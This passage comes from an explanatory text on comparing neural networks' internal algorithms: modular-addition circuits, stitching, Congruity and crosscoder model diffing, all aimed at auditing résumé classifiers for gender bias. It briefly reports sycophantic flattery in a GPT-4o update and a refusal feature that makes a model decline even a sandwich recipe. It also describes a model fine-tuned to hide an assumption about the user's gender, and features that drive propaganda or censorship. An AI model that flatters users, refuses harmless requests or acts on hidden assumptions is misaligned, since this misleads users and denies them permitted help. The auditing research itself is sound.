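The formulas differ only in the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor makes the Pizza algorithm weak when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre although the sums differ. Modulo 59 there are no exact opposites, but on a circle with $k = 1$ the factor is 1 for two equal numbers and only 0.027 for numbers 29 apart. On a circle with $k = 2$, the factor for the same pair is 0.999, so a network with several circles can compensate for the pairs on which any one circle is weak.

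### Tests that separate the two networks

Zhong and colleagues turned the difference between the formulas into measurements. Gradient symmetry compares how the logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 randomly chosen combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$s_g = \text{average of } \operatorname{sim}\!\Big(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\; \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\Big)$$

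The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the symmetry is 100%. In the Clock formula, the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa, and the similarity between the two gradients is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs. A saliency map would display these same gradients, but the test compares two gradients within one network rather than maps between networks.

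Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference $a - b$. The Clock formula always gives 1 for this logit, while the Pizza formula gives $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Zhong and colleagues group the sums by $a - b$, take the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, average over the groups and divide by the standard deviation over all sums. A perfect Pizza network scores 0 because the difference alone determines its correct logit. A score near 1 means that the difference hardly affects the correct logit. They found that Pizza networks typically score between 0 and 0.4 and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

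In an intervention called circle isolation, Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except one or more circles, then checked which sums the network still got right.

| Test | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six main embedding directions (three circles) | 91.4% | 100% |

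With a single circle, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the network with learned attention, the accuracy didn't depend on $a - b$.

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula fit that well only because it shares a factor with the Pizza formula, but a researcher who knew only the Clock algorithm might have accepted it.

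To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. But the share of learned attention doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, they obtained a network with fully learned attention and a gradient symmetry of 99.5%, which makes it a Pizza network by their criteria. Only about a third of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future study.

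### A reply based on groups of neurons

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded the same two networks and concluded that both use the same algorithm. They looked at the neurons of the multilayer perceptron, in groups:

1. For each neuron, they recorded its input on all 3,481 sums, which gives a grid of 59 by 59 numbers.
2. They used a Fourier transform to find the frequency at which the pattern in the grid repeats.
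3. They put all neurons with the same frequency into one group, so that each sum became one point whose coordinates are the inputs to those neurons.
4. They examined the shape that the 3,481 points form.

A network that has already added the angles would place the points on a ring, because their position would depend only on $a + b$. A network that averages the embeddings would fill a disc, because the distance from the centre would also depend on $a - b$. Both networks produced a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which took four dimensions to represent.

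They also prove why these shapes arise. Earlier work had found that most neurons in this layer receive the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2)$$

The points form a disc if the shifts $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are equal in every neuron of a group, and a torus if the shifts are independent. Neither case can produce a ring, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

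To see whether the pattern holds beyond two networks, the researchers trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responds to most strongly. They then measured the distance between the network types' distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic. The distance was 0.03 between constant and learned attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the perceptron with side-by-side inputs.

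The reply is less convincing about the tests that Zhong and colleagues proposed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed distance irrelevance and gradient symmetry for many networks, this time over all combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The scores of the two types of network overlapped, so neither measure can always identify a network's type. They describe the two types as very close under all metrics. The types were fairly close on distance irrelevance, with a discrepancy of 0.21, but the discrepancy on gradient symmetry was 0.775, which they label "very strong" in their results. They also report that some neurons in the networks with learned attention respond directly to $a + b$ as well, because attention acts as a weak form of multiplication. The Clock algorithm needs this kind of multiplication, so some of the original difference between the types remains.

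### How far the dispute turns on the level of description

The two teams' findings can both be true because the teams measured different things. Zhong and colleagues measured how the outputs depend on the inputs and how damaging the embeddings affects the outputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the shape of the values at one point inside the network.

The shape describes the 3,481 sums that the network receives. Gradient symmetry describes its response to slightly altered embeddings, which it never receives in normal use. Two networks can therefore have the same disc but different gradients. The disc also accounts for variance, and a pattern that makes up less than 1% of the variance can still affect the output if later weights amplify it.

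The reply weakens the claim that the network with learned attention is a textbook Clock. The network's gradient symmetry of 33% was already evidence against that claim, since a pure Clock would score about 0. But the reply doesn't explain away the circle isolation results. When Zhong and colleagues damaged both networks' embeddings in the same way, one network failed on pairs of numbers that differed by particular amounts and the other didn't. That difference matters for predicting where a network will fail, whatever the algorithms are called.

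McCracken and colleagues argue that, at a more abstract level, both circuits are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use, the networks do this approximately, with one group of neurons for each frequency. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found that pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain perceptrons. At this level, the distance factor and the way a network combines the embeddings are implementation details.

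Whether two larger models run the same algorithm also depends on the level at which they are compared. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two language models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and import statements, Wilam counted the neurons that were active whenever the element appeared in its proper role but not when its keyword appeared in a comment or a string. The models were moderately similar in which elements had many such neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But they differed quite a lot in where these neurons were most prominent, which was around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam used the same fixed activation threshold for both models, so the counts depend on the scale of each model's activations.

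The auditor should choose a level of description before comparing the résumé classifiers. For a regulator who wants to know whether gender plays any role, it might be enough to say that both classifiers infer gender and use it. But to predict what happens to an applicant whose name suggests one gender and whose pronoun suggests another, the auditor has to describe how each classifier combines the two cues.

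### Several explanations can fit one network

Even at a fixed level, a network may not have a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate passes the agreed tests, much as a model in statistics is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

They examined the two usual ways of finding an explanation. A researcher can locate a circuit first and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm first and then look for where the network carries it out. The second approach relies on interchange interventions, which work like activation patching but test a specific prediction. Suppose the proposed algorithm for a résumé classifier is "infer gender from the name, then subtract 0.6 for women", and the researcher suspects that two neurons in layer 4 store the inferred gender.

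1. Patch the values of those two neurons from Mark's run into Maria's.
2. Work out what the algorithm predicts when its variable "gender" changes from female to male and everything else stays the same.
3. Check whether the classifier's output matches the prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many pairs. A score of 1 means the algorithm's variable and the chosen neurons behave alike under every intervention tested.

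Méloux and colleagues tried every possibility in the tiny exclusive-or network described earlier and found more than one valid explanation at every stage. There were several perfect circuits, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. There were also two perfectly aligned algorithms, and a single algorithm could match several different groups of neurons with an accuracy of 1. They counted two explanations as conflicting only if both concerned the same behaviour and used the same kind of simplification, so different levels of description don't account for the result.

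Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Researchers who want more can set stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several independent kinds of test.

If the auditor finds that algorithm P fits classifier A and algorithm Q fits classifier B, P might still fit B just as well. The auditor therefore has to test both algorithms on both classifiers:

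| | Fits classifier A | Fits classifier B | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm P | yes | yes | P doesn't separate the classifiers |
| Algorithm Q | no | yes | The classifiers differ at the level that Q describes |

A failed fit is therefore more informative than a successful one, provided the search for the right neurons was equally thorough in both classifiers. Zhong and colleagues used this logic when they tested both formulas on the network with constant attention instead of stopping once one fitted fairly well.

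### Representation similarity and stitching

Testing algorithms one by one works only if the right ones are on the list. Another approach is to compare the activations of two models directly, without naming an algorithm. Representation similarity measures how well one model's activations can be mapped onto another's. A simple version runs both models on the same inputs, collects their activations in two tables $R$ and $R'$ with one row per input, and finds the matrix $T$ that makes the error

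$$\lVert R\,T - R' \rVert$$

as small as possible. Since a good map in one direction doesn't guarantee a good one in the other, the researcher should fit both.

High similarity can hide the difference that an auditor cares about. If gender accounts for 1% of the variance in classifier A's activations and is missing from B's, a linear map from A to B can be perfect, and the map from B to A can still capture 99% of the variance. Even perfect similarity in both directions doesn't show that the classifiers use the information in the same way. Suppose instead that A and B are identical up to the last layer and both store an applicant's experience $x$ and gender $g$, but A's last layer computes $x$ and B's computes $x - 0.6g$.

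Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes joining the first layers of one model to the last layers of another and training a small layer in between to translate the activations, while both original models stay frozen. If the combined model is nearly as accurate as the originals, researchers usually conclude that their representations are similar. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found in 2021 that networks trained on the same task under different conditions could often be stitched with little loss of accuracy.

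High accuracy after stitching is weaker evidence that two models run the same algorithm than it first seemed. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched small image networks at layers that don't correspond. Accuracy was often high when activations from a later layer of the first network replaced those of an earlier layer in the second, even if the layers were far apart. They suspect that the stitching layer learns to produce activations that happen to lead to the right answer, rather than the ones the second network normally receives.

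*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that the usual procedure can fail to distinguish models that rely on different cues. The stitching layer can also exploit a cue that neither model has learned to use, as long as the cue helps to predict the labels. In a résumé audit, if the auditor trains the stitching layer on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the layer might learn to use gender. The combined model would then be biased even if neither classifier was.

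The same paper proposes a modified form of stitching that separates such models better. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends a simpler precaution: training the layer to reproduce the second model's activations, instead of the correct labels, before measuring the combined model's accuracy. The stitch then scores well only if the activations match and the second model can use them. For the classifiers, the auditor should also measure the combined model's swap effect, since overall accuracy would hardly change if the gender signal were lost.

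### Congruity, a comparison without a named algorithm

A single similarity score is also hard to interpret, because two networks can follow the same algorithm and still have quite different activations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address this by comparing sets of networks instead of single ones. Their starting point is the result of Méloux and colleagues that algorithms and circuits don't correspond one to one. They call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one of them also implements the other. Their procedure, Congruity, estimates this as follows:

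1. In each model, find the components that don't matter for the task.
2. Create variants of each model by changing only those components, for instance by replacing their outputs with outputs from a different input. Each variant should still follow the original algorithm.
3. Draw two variants of the first model and one of the second, run them on the same inputs and record their activations.
4. Check whether the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model's variant. The distance is the error of the best linear maps in both directions. If so, add 1 to a count $s$.
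5. Do the same with the roles of the two models reversed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for $n$ rounds and compute

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \Big|\frac{s}{n} - 1\Big|$$

If both models follow the same algorithm, a variant from the other model should be closer about half the time. The count then averages 1 per round, and Congruity is 1. If the algorithms differ, variants of the same model should always be closer to each other, so the count averages 2 and Congruity is 0. For example, 100 rounds give 200 comparisons. If variants of the same model are closer in 110 of them, Congruity is 0.9, and if they are closer in 190, it is 0.1.

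Sun and Toneva first calibrated the procedure on a task with known algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand as small programs and translated them into transformers. Four solutions sort the list first. One of these then checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts match.

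For each solution, they trained 100 variants that had to keep the same intermediate steps. The variants had 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same solution had high Congruity. Among the four sorting solutions it averaged 0.43, and between sorting and counting solutions it averaged 0.01. The procedure thus distinguished sorting from counting and also detected finer differences among the sorting solutions. Because network size varied so much within each solution, the scores can't simply reflect architecture.

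The second test used existing models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing heads outside the known circuit, and they compared activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

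This agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the calibration. The two families also differ in training data and architecture, and every pair of models with the same circuit came from the same family, so the low score between families could partly reflect those differences. Two pairs don't fit the pattern, as Congruity was raised between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, though they suggest the heads that copy names may be similar.

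A third experiment shows that scores from different tasks aren't comparable. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it names a word's part of speech. Across all next tokens, Congruity was 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting solutions. They used this score as a baseline and looked for kinds of token that scored higher, such as full stops and closing brackets. An auditor would likewise need a baseline from the same task, such as the score between two training runs of the same classifier.

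Measuring congruity also requires some knowledge of the circuit. Sun and Toneva point out that the auditor doesn't need to find the smallest possible circuit, only a set of components that don't matter, which activation patching can identify. But if the auditor changes a head that does matter, the variants no longer follow the original algorithm and the comparison is meaningless. The choice of changes also sets the level of description, because it determines which networks count as versions of the same algorithm. If congruity is high and somebody has already explained one model, the explanation may carry over to the other. But congruity is only a number, so when it is low, the auditor learns that the models probably differ but not how.

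For the two résumé classifiers, the auditor could treat the heads found by activation patching as the circuit and vary the others. Most of the activations will reflect experience and skills, so the auditor should compare how the activations change between Maria's and Mark's applications rather than the activations themselves. This adaptation is untested, and it wouldn't reveal the direction of a bias. A linear map can turn one classifier's gender signal into its negative, so a classifier that adds points for women and one that subtracts them could have a Congruity close to 1.

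## Searching for differences without a prior guess

Name swaps, patching between name pairs and tests of a proposed algorithm all depend on a prior suspicion, in this case about gender. If classifier B also marked down applicants who mention a career break, the name pairs would not reveal it, because both applications in a pair mention the same break.

Researchers call this open-ended search model diffing, after the "diffs" that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter its users. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the change before the public saw it.

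### How a crosscoder compares two models

Measures of representation similarity summarise a comparison in one number. A crosscoder breaks it down into thousands of features that an analyst can inspect one by one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method as an extension of the sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that query-key attribution relies on. For two models it works as follows:

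1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations $a_A$ and $a_B$ at one layer each.
2. Turn each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero. The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)$$

3. Rebuild each model's activation from this shared list, using a separate decoder for each model. The decoder vector $d_i^m$ is what feature $i$ adds to the activation of model $m$, and $b_m$ is a constant:

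$$\hat a_m = b_m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m$$

4. Adjust all the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert a_m - \hat a_m \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features low, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Each model has its own decoder, so the two models can use different coordinates, or even activation vectors of different sizes. A feature counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs. An analyst finds out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

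The length of the decoder vectors shows how much each model has of a feature. The relative decoder norm for classifier B is

$$R_i^B = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

The relative norm is 1 for a feature exclusive to B, 0 for one exclusive to A, and 0.5 for one they share equally. Suppose a feature for career breaks has a decoder norm of 1.0 in B and 0.1 in A. When it is active with a strength of 3, it accounts for a vector of length 3 in B's activation and one of length 0.3 in A's. Its relative norm is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, so it belongs almost entirely to B.

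Some researchers use a different formula, so their cut-offs aren't interchangeable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, which gives the same feature

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1.0 - 0.1}{1.0}\Big) = 0.95$$

They call features above 0.9 exclusive and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. A feature with norms of 1.0 and 0.15 would pass the 0.9 cut-off under their formula (0.925) but not under the other one (0.87). One of their two models also had larger activations throughout, which pushed the values for shared features above 0.5.

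Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those the models shared, and between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. But the researchers couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive features tend to activate very often and respond to several unrelated things.

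The features of separately trained models may not fall into three groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The relative norms showed no clear division, so any cut-off between shared and exclusive features was somewhat arbitrary.

The relative norm also ignores direction. In the Claude comparison, the two decoder vectors of a shared feature almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts features by the angle between the two vectors as well as by the norms. The angle could matter a lot for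 résumé classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model. By norm alone, a "female name" feature with a norm of 1 in both classifiers would count as shared even if its two vectors pointed in opposite directions. For separately trained classifiers, the angle means little because their coordinates don't correspond.

### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens.

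They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature really adds a vector of length 1.0 to B's activation and one of length 0.3 to A's, and that no other feature helps to reconstruct them. If the feature has a strength of 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.6, the best decoder norm $n$ for a true length $c$ minimises

$$(c - n)^2 + 0.6\, n$$

The solution is $n = c - 0.3$, or zero if that would be negative. B's norm becomes 0.7 and A's becomes 0, so the relative norm rises from 0.77 to 1. The crosscoder no longer represents the feature in A, so A's share of it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

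The other way is latent decoupling, in which a concept shared by both models is split into two features, one for each model. If the concept has a norm of 1 in each model, representing it as a single feature gives a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. Two features that are always active together, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1, give the same total penalty, so training doesn't favour the correct solution, the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one in each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

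To fix this, they enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, with a fixed budget of $k$ per input on average. This method has no penalty on decoder norms, so nothing pushes a small norm to zero any more. A pair of twins also takes up two places in the budget, where one shared feature would need only one.

To compare the two versions, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a supposedly B-only feature's decoder vector that best fits A's activations, then does the same for B's. If the best multiples are 0.05 for A and 1.0 for B, their ratio of 0.05 supports the claim that the feature is exclusive to B. A ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both models. Because the check fits B's vector to A's activations, it only makes sense for models with a common base.

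Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder with the penalty labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed the check, while most of the exclusive features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

They also tested whether the exclusive features affect behaviour. They added some of these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting output probabilities and the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half.

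Even the BatchTopK dictionary is incomplete. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap near the start of answers but only 59% over whole answers, where the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as the features did. So the classifiers may treat career breaks differently even if a crosscoder finds no exclusive feature for them. The results also come from the middle layers of small models.

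### Tests with planted features

Nobody knows which features in real models are truly exclusive to one model, so researchers also test crosscoders on artificial activations in which they have planted the features.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, gave two artificial models 64 shared features and another 32 exclusive to each. They used a block crosscoder, in which each dictionary entry is a small group of directions. This design suits concepts that don't lie along a single line, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The crosscoder often merged a feature exclusive to one model and an unrelated feature exclusive to the other into one block. Such a block has sizeable decoder weights in both models, so an analyst would probably mistake it for a shared feature.

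Jerpelea and Ananthram stress that this problem is specific to blocks. In an ordinary crosscoder, one number sets the strength of a feature in both models, so two merged features would always have to be active together and at the same strength. A block with three numbers can use one for A's feature and two for B's. Collisions became much rarer when the researchers reserved separate blocks for each model.

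They took this remedy from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who had tested it on ordinary crosscoders with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Reserving features for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false alarms, such as shared concepts labelled as exclusive. Every version of the crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so an auditor who stops training early will tend to miss exclusive concepts.

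Artificial activations are simpler than real ones, so an auditor can run a harder test by fine-tuning a copy of classifier A to penalize an arbitrary detail, such as chess as a hobby, and checking whether a crosscoder trained on A and the copy detects this difference.

### Comparing models with different architectures

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published what they describe as the first use of crosscoders on models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. When they trained one on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of only 0.89. The invented feature with norms of 1.0 and 0.1 would have been more exclusive than that average.

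The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into three parts before training: features for A alone, for B alone, and for both. The decoder vectors for A-only features are fixed at zero in B, and vice versa. The main runs used BatchTopK and 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model alone, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers first had to match up corresponding stretches of text.

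They compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. These were the clearest features:

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers, where the model normally refuses |
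| DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B | The same | Propaganda-like answers | No censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected texts |

The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about the copyright feature, so it is the study's best evidence that the method can find differences nobody thought of. The feature controls the refusal rather than the model's memory of the texts, since the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original when the researchers suppressed it.

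In this kind of crosscoder, an exclusive feature has a relative norm of 1 by construction, so the norm is not evidence that the feature is really exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated a feature's vector with this map, amplified the feature in both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and all the features in the table scored 5. However, a feature will also look exclusive if the linear map translates it badly. Over a sample of features, the dedicated version produced more scores of 5 than a standard crosscoder.

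Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, because most of the features in the exclusive parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depend on the random seed. In three runs with different seeds, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower features about China, such as one about the status of Taiwan, each appeared in only two. An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent alignment with the Communist Party, but not along a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

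The size of the exclusive parts matters too. With 1% or 3% instead of 5%, the crosscoder missed some of the narrower features about China. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) addresses this sensitivity by training 48 crosscoders, 36 with dedicated features and 12 without, that differ in dictionary size, sparsity and other settings. An auditor who can do only a few runs should at least vary the seed, and should trust a feature more if it appears in several of them.

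### When two models share a base

If both classifiers come from the same base model, the auditor can use stage-wise dictionaries instead. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and then fine-tune this dictionary along with the model. Feature 500 in the new dictionary started out as feature 500 in the old one, so the auditor can compare their directions. If a feature's vector was (1, 0) before fine-tuning and is (0.6, 0.8) afterwards, the cosine similarity is 0.6, and the feature has turned considerably. The auditor would fine-tune one copy of the base dictionary for each classifier and look for features that turned in only one copy.

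Jiralerspong and Bricken's method, by contrast, works for models with nothing in common, but it ran into difficulties in early experiments with a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant of the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the differences between the models are small.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used stage-wise dictionaries to study how language models change when trained to take images as input. In three model families, they kept the features that had turned the most and were active on questions about images, then picked out those that were more active on questions about spatial relations. Some of these features might respond only to words such as "left" in the question, so they replaced the questions with neutral ones and kept the features that stayed active,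 about 60% of them.

Removing one of the strongest remaining features lowered accuracy on its spatial relation by 10 to 15% on average, depending on the model family. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by 1.5% at most. The researchers tested each feature on the pictures that activated it most, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of pictures.

Both stage-wise dictionaries and crosscoders can miss a change in how often a model uses a feature. Crosscoders are especially prone to this because they compute a single strength for each feature from both models' activations, so the analyst can't tell which model made the feature active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, solve this for models with a common base. They trained crosscoders jointly on a large teacher language model and two versions of a smaller student, from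 before and after it learned from the teacher. To read feature strengths for one version of the student, they fed its activation into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged, a method they call the swap readout.

In all three experiments, the student acquired no new features and adopted none of the features exclusive to the teacher. Over 98% of its frequently used features were active about as often as before, with changes of less than 20%, but a few changed more. In one experiment, a feature for the word "Wait", which marks points where the model reconsiders its reasoning, was active 35% less often after training, almost exactly matching the teacher. An analyst who looked only for exclusive features would have reported that the student hadn't changed.

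For the résumé classifiers, the auditor could put A's activation in both places, then B's, and compare which features are active on the same applications. But crosscoders and swap readouts, like measures of representation similarity, miss any difference that arises only after the chosen layer.

### Having a language model read both models' answers

All these methods require access to the models' activations, which vendors of commercial models rarely give. A cheaper option is to collect both models' answers to the same prompts and have a third language model describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this in February 2026 in four steps:

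1. They collected answers from both models to 1,000 real prompts from users of chatbots.
2. A language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
3. They grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".
4. On 500 new prompts, another language model judged whether the hypothesis applied and, if so, whether it pointed to the right model.

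A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts it applies to, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts for which it identifies the right model. If a hypothesis applies to 50 of 500 prompts and identifies the right model for 40 of them, its frequency is 10% and its accuracy is 80%.

They compared this with a method based on sparse autoencoder features, which also uses only the models' outputs. A separate "reader" model processes both models' answers, and the analyst looks for features in the reader that are more active on one model's answers than on the other's. The features therefore describe the texts, not the internals of the models that wrote them.

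The two methods produced hypotheses that scored about equally on frequency, accuracy and interest, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. The study didn't include a crosscoder, so it doesn't show that reading outputs is as good as comparing activations.

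Kempf and colleagues also used models with a planted difference. They compared a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on risky financial advice with the original, and both methods found the harmful advice, although it showed up in only 3.4% of prompts. In a case closer to the auditor's problem, they used a version of Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but both reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

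Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Few of the prompts gave it a reason to, and even when a prompt does, the model expresses the assumption rarely and inconsistently. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. More suitable prompts might also have helped, but choosing them requires already suspecting that gender matters.

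A language model that looks for differences can also report ones that hardly matter. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* used this approach in 2024 to compare one model's answers to users with female-sounding and male-sounding names. Its appendix lists differences such as simpler language, where the split was only 52.2% to 47.8%. According to the appendix, the language model's ratings were overly sensitive compared with people's.

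An accurate description of how two models' outputs differ doesn't show which internal difference is responsible. If B's summaries of women's applications are shorter than A's, B may have a feature that A lacks, use a shared feature more often, or treat the same feature differently in its later layers. A model can also change internally while its outputs stay the same. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its average score on a test of conversation quality rose only from 7.35 to 7.39, but a linear classifier using the model's activations became worse at separating preferred from rejected answers.

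### Following up a candidate feature

A crosscoder gives the auditor a list of candidate differences, most of which are probably false positives. Suppose a feature exclusive to B seems to represent career breaks, judging by the texts that activate it most. The auditor can check it in three steps.

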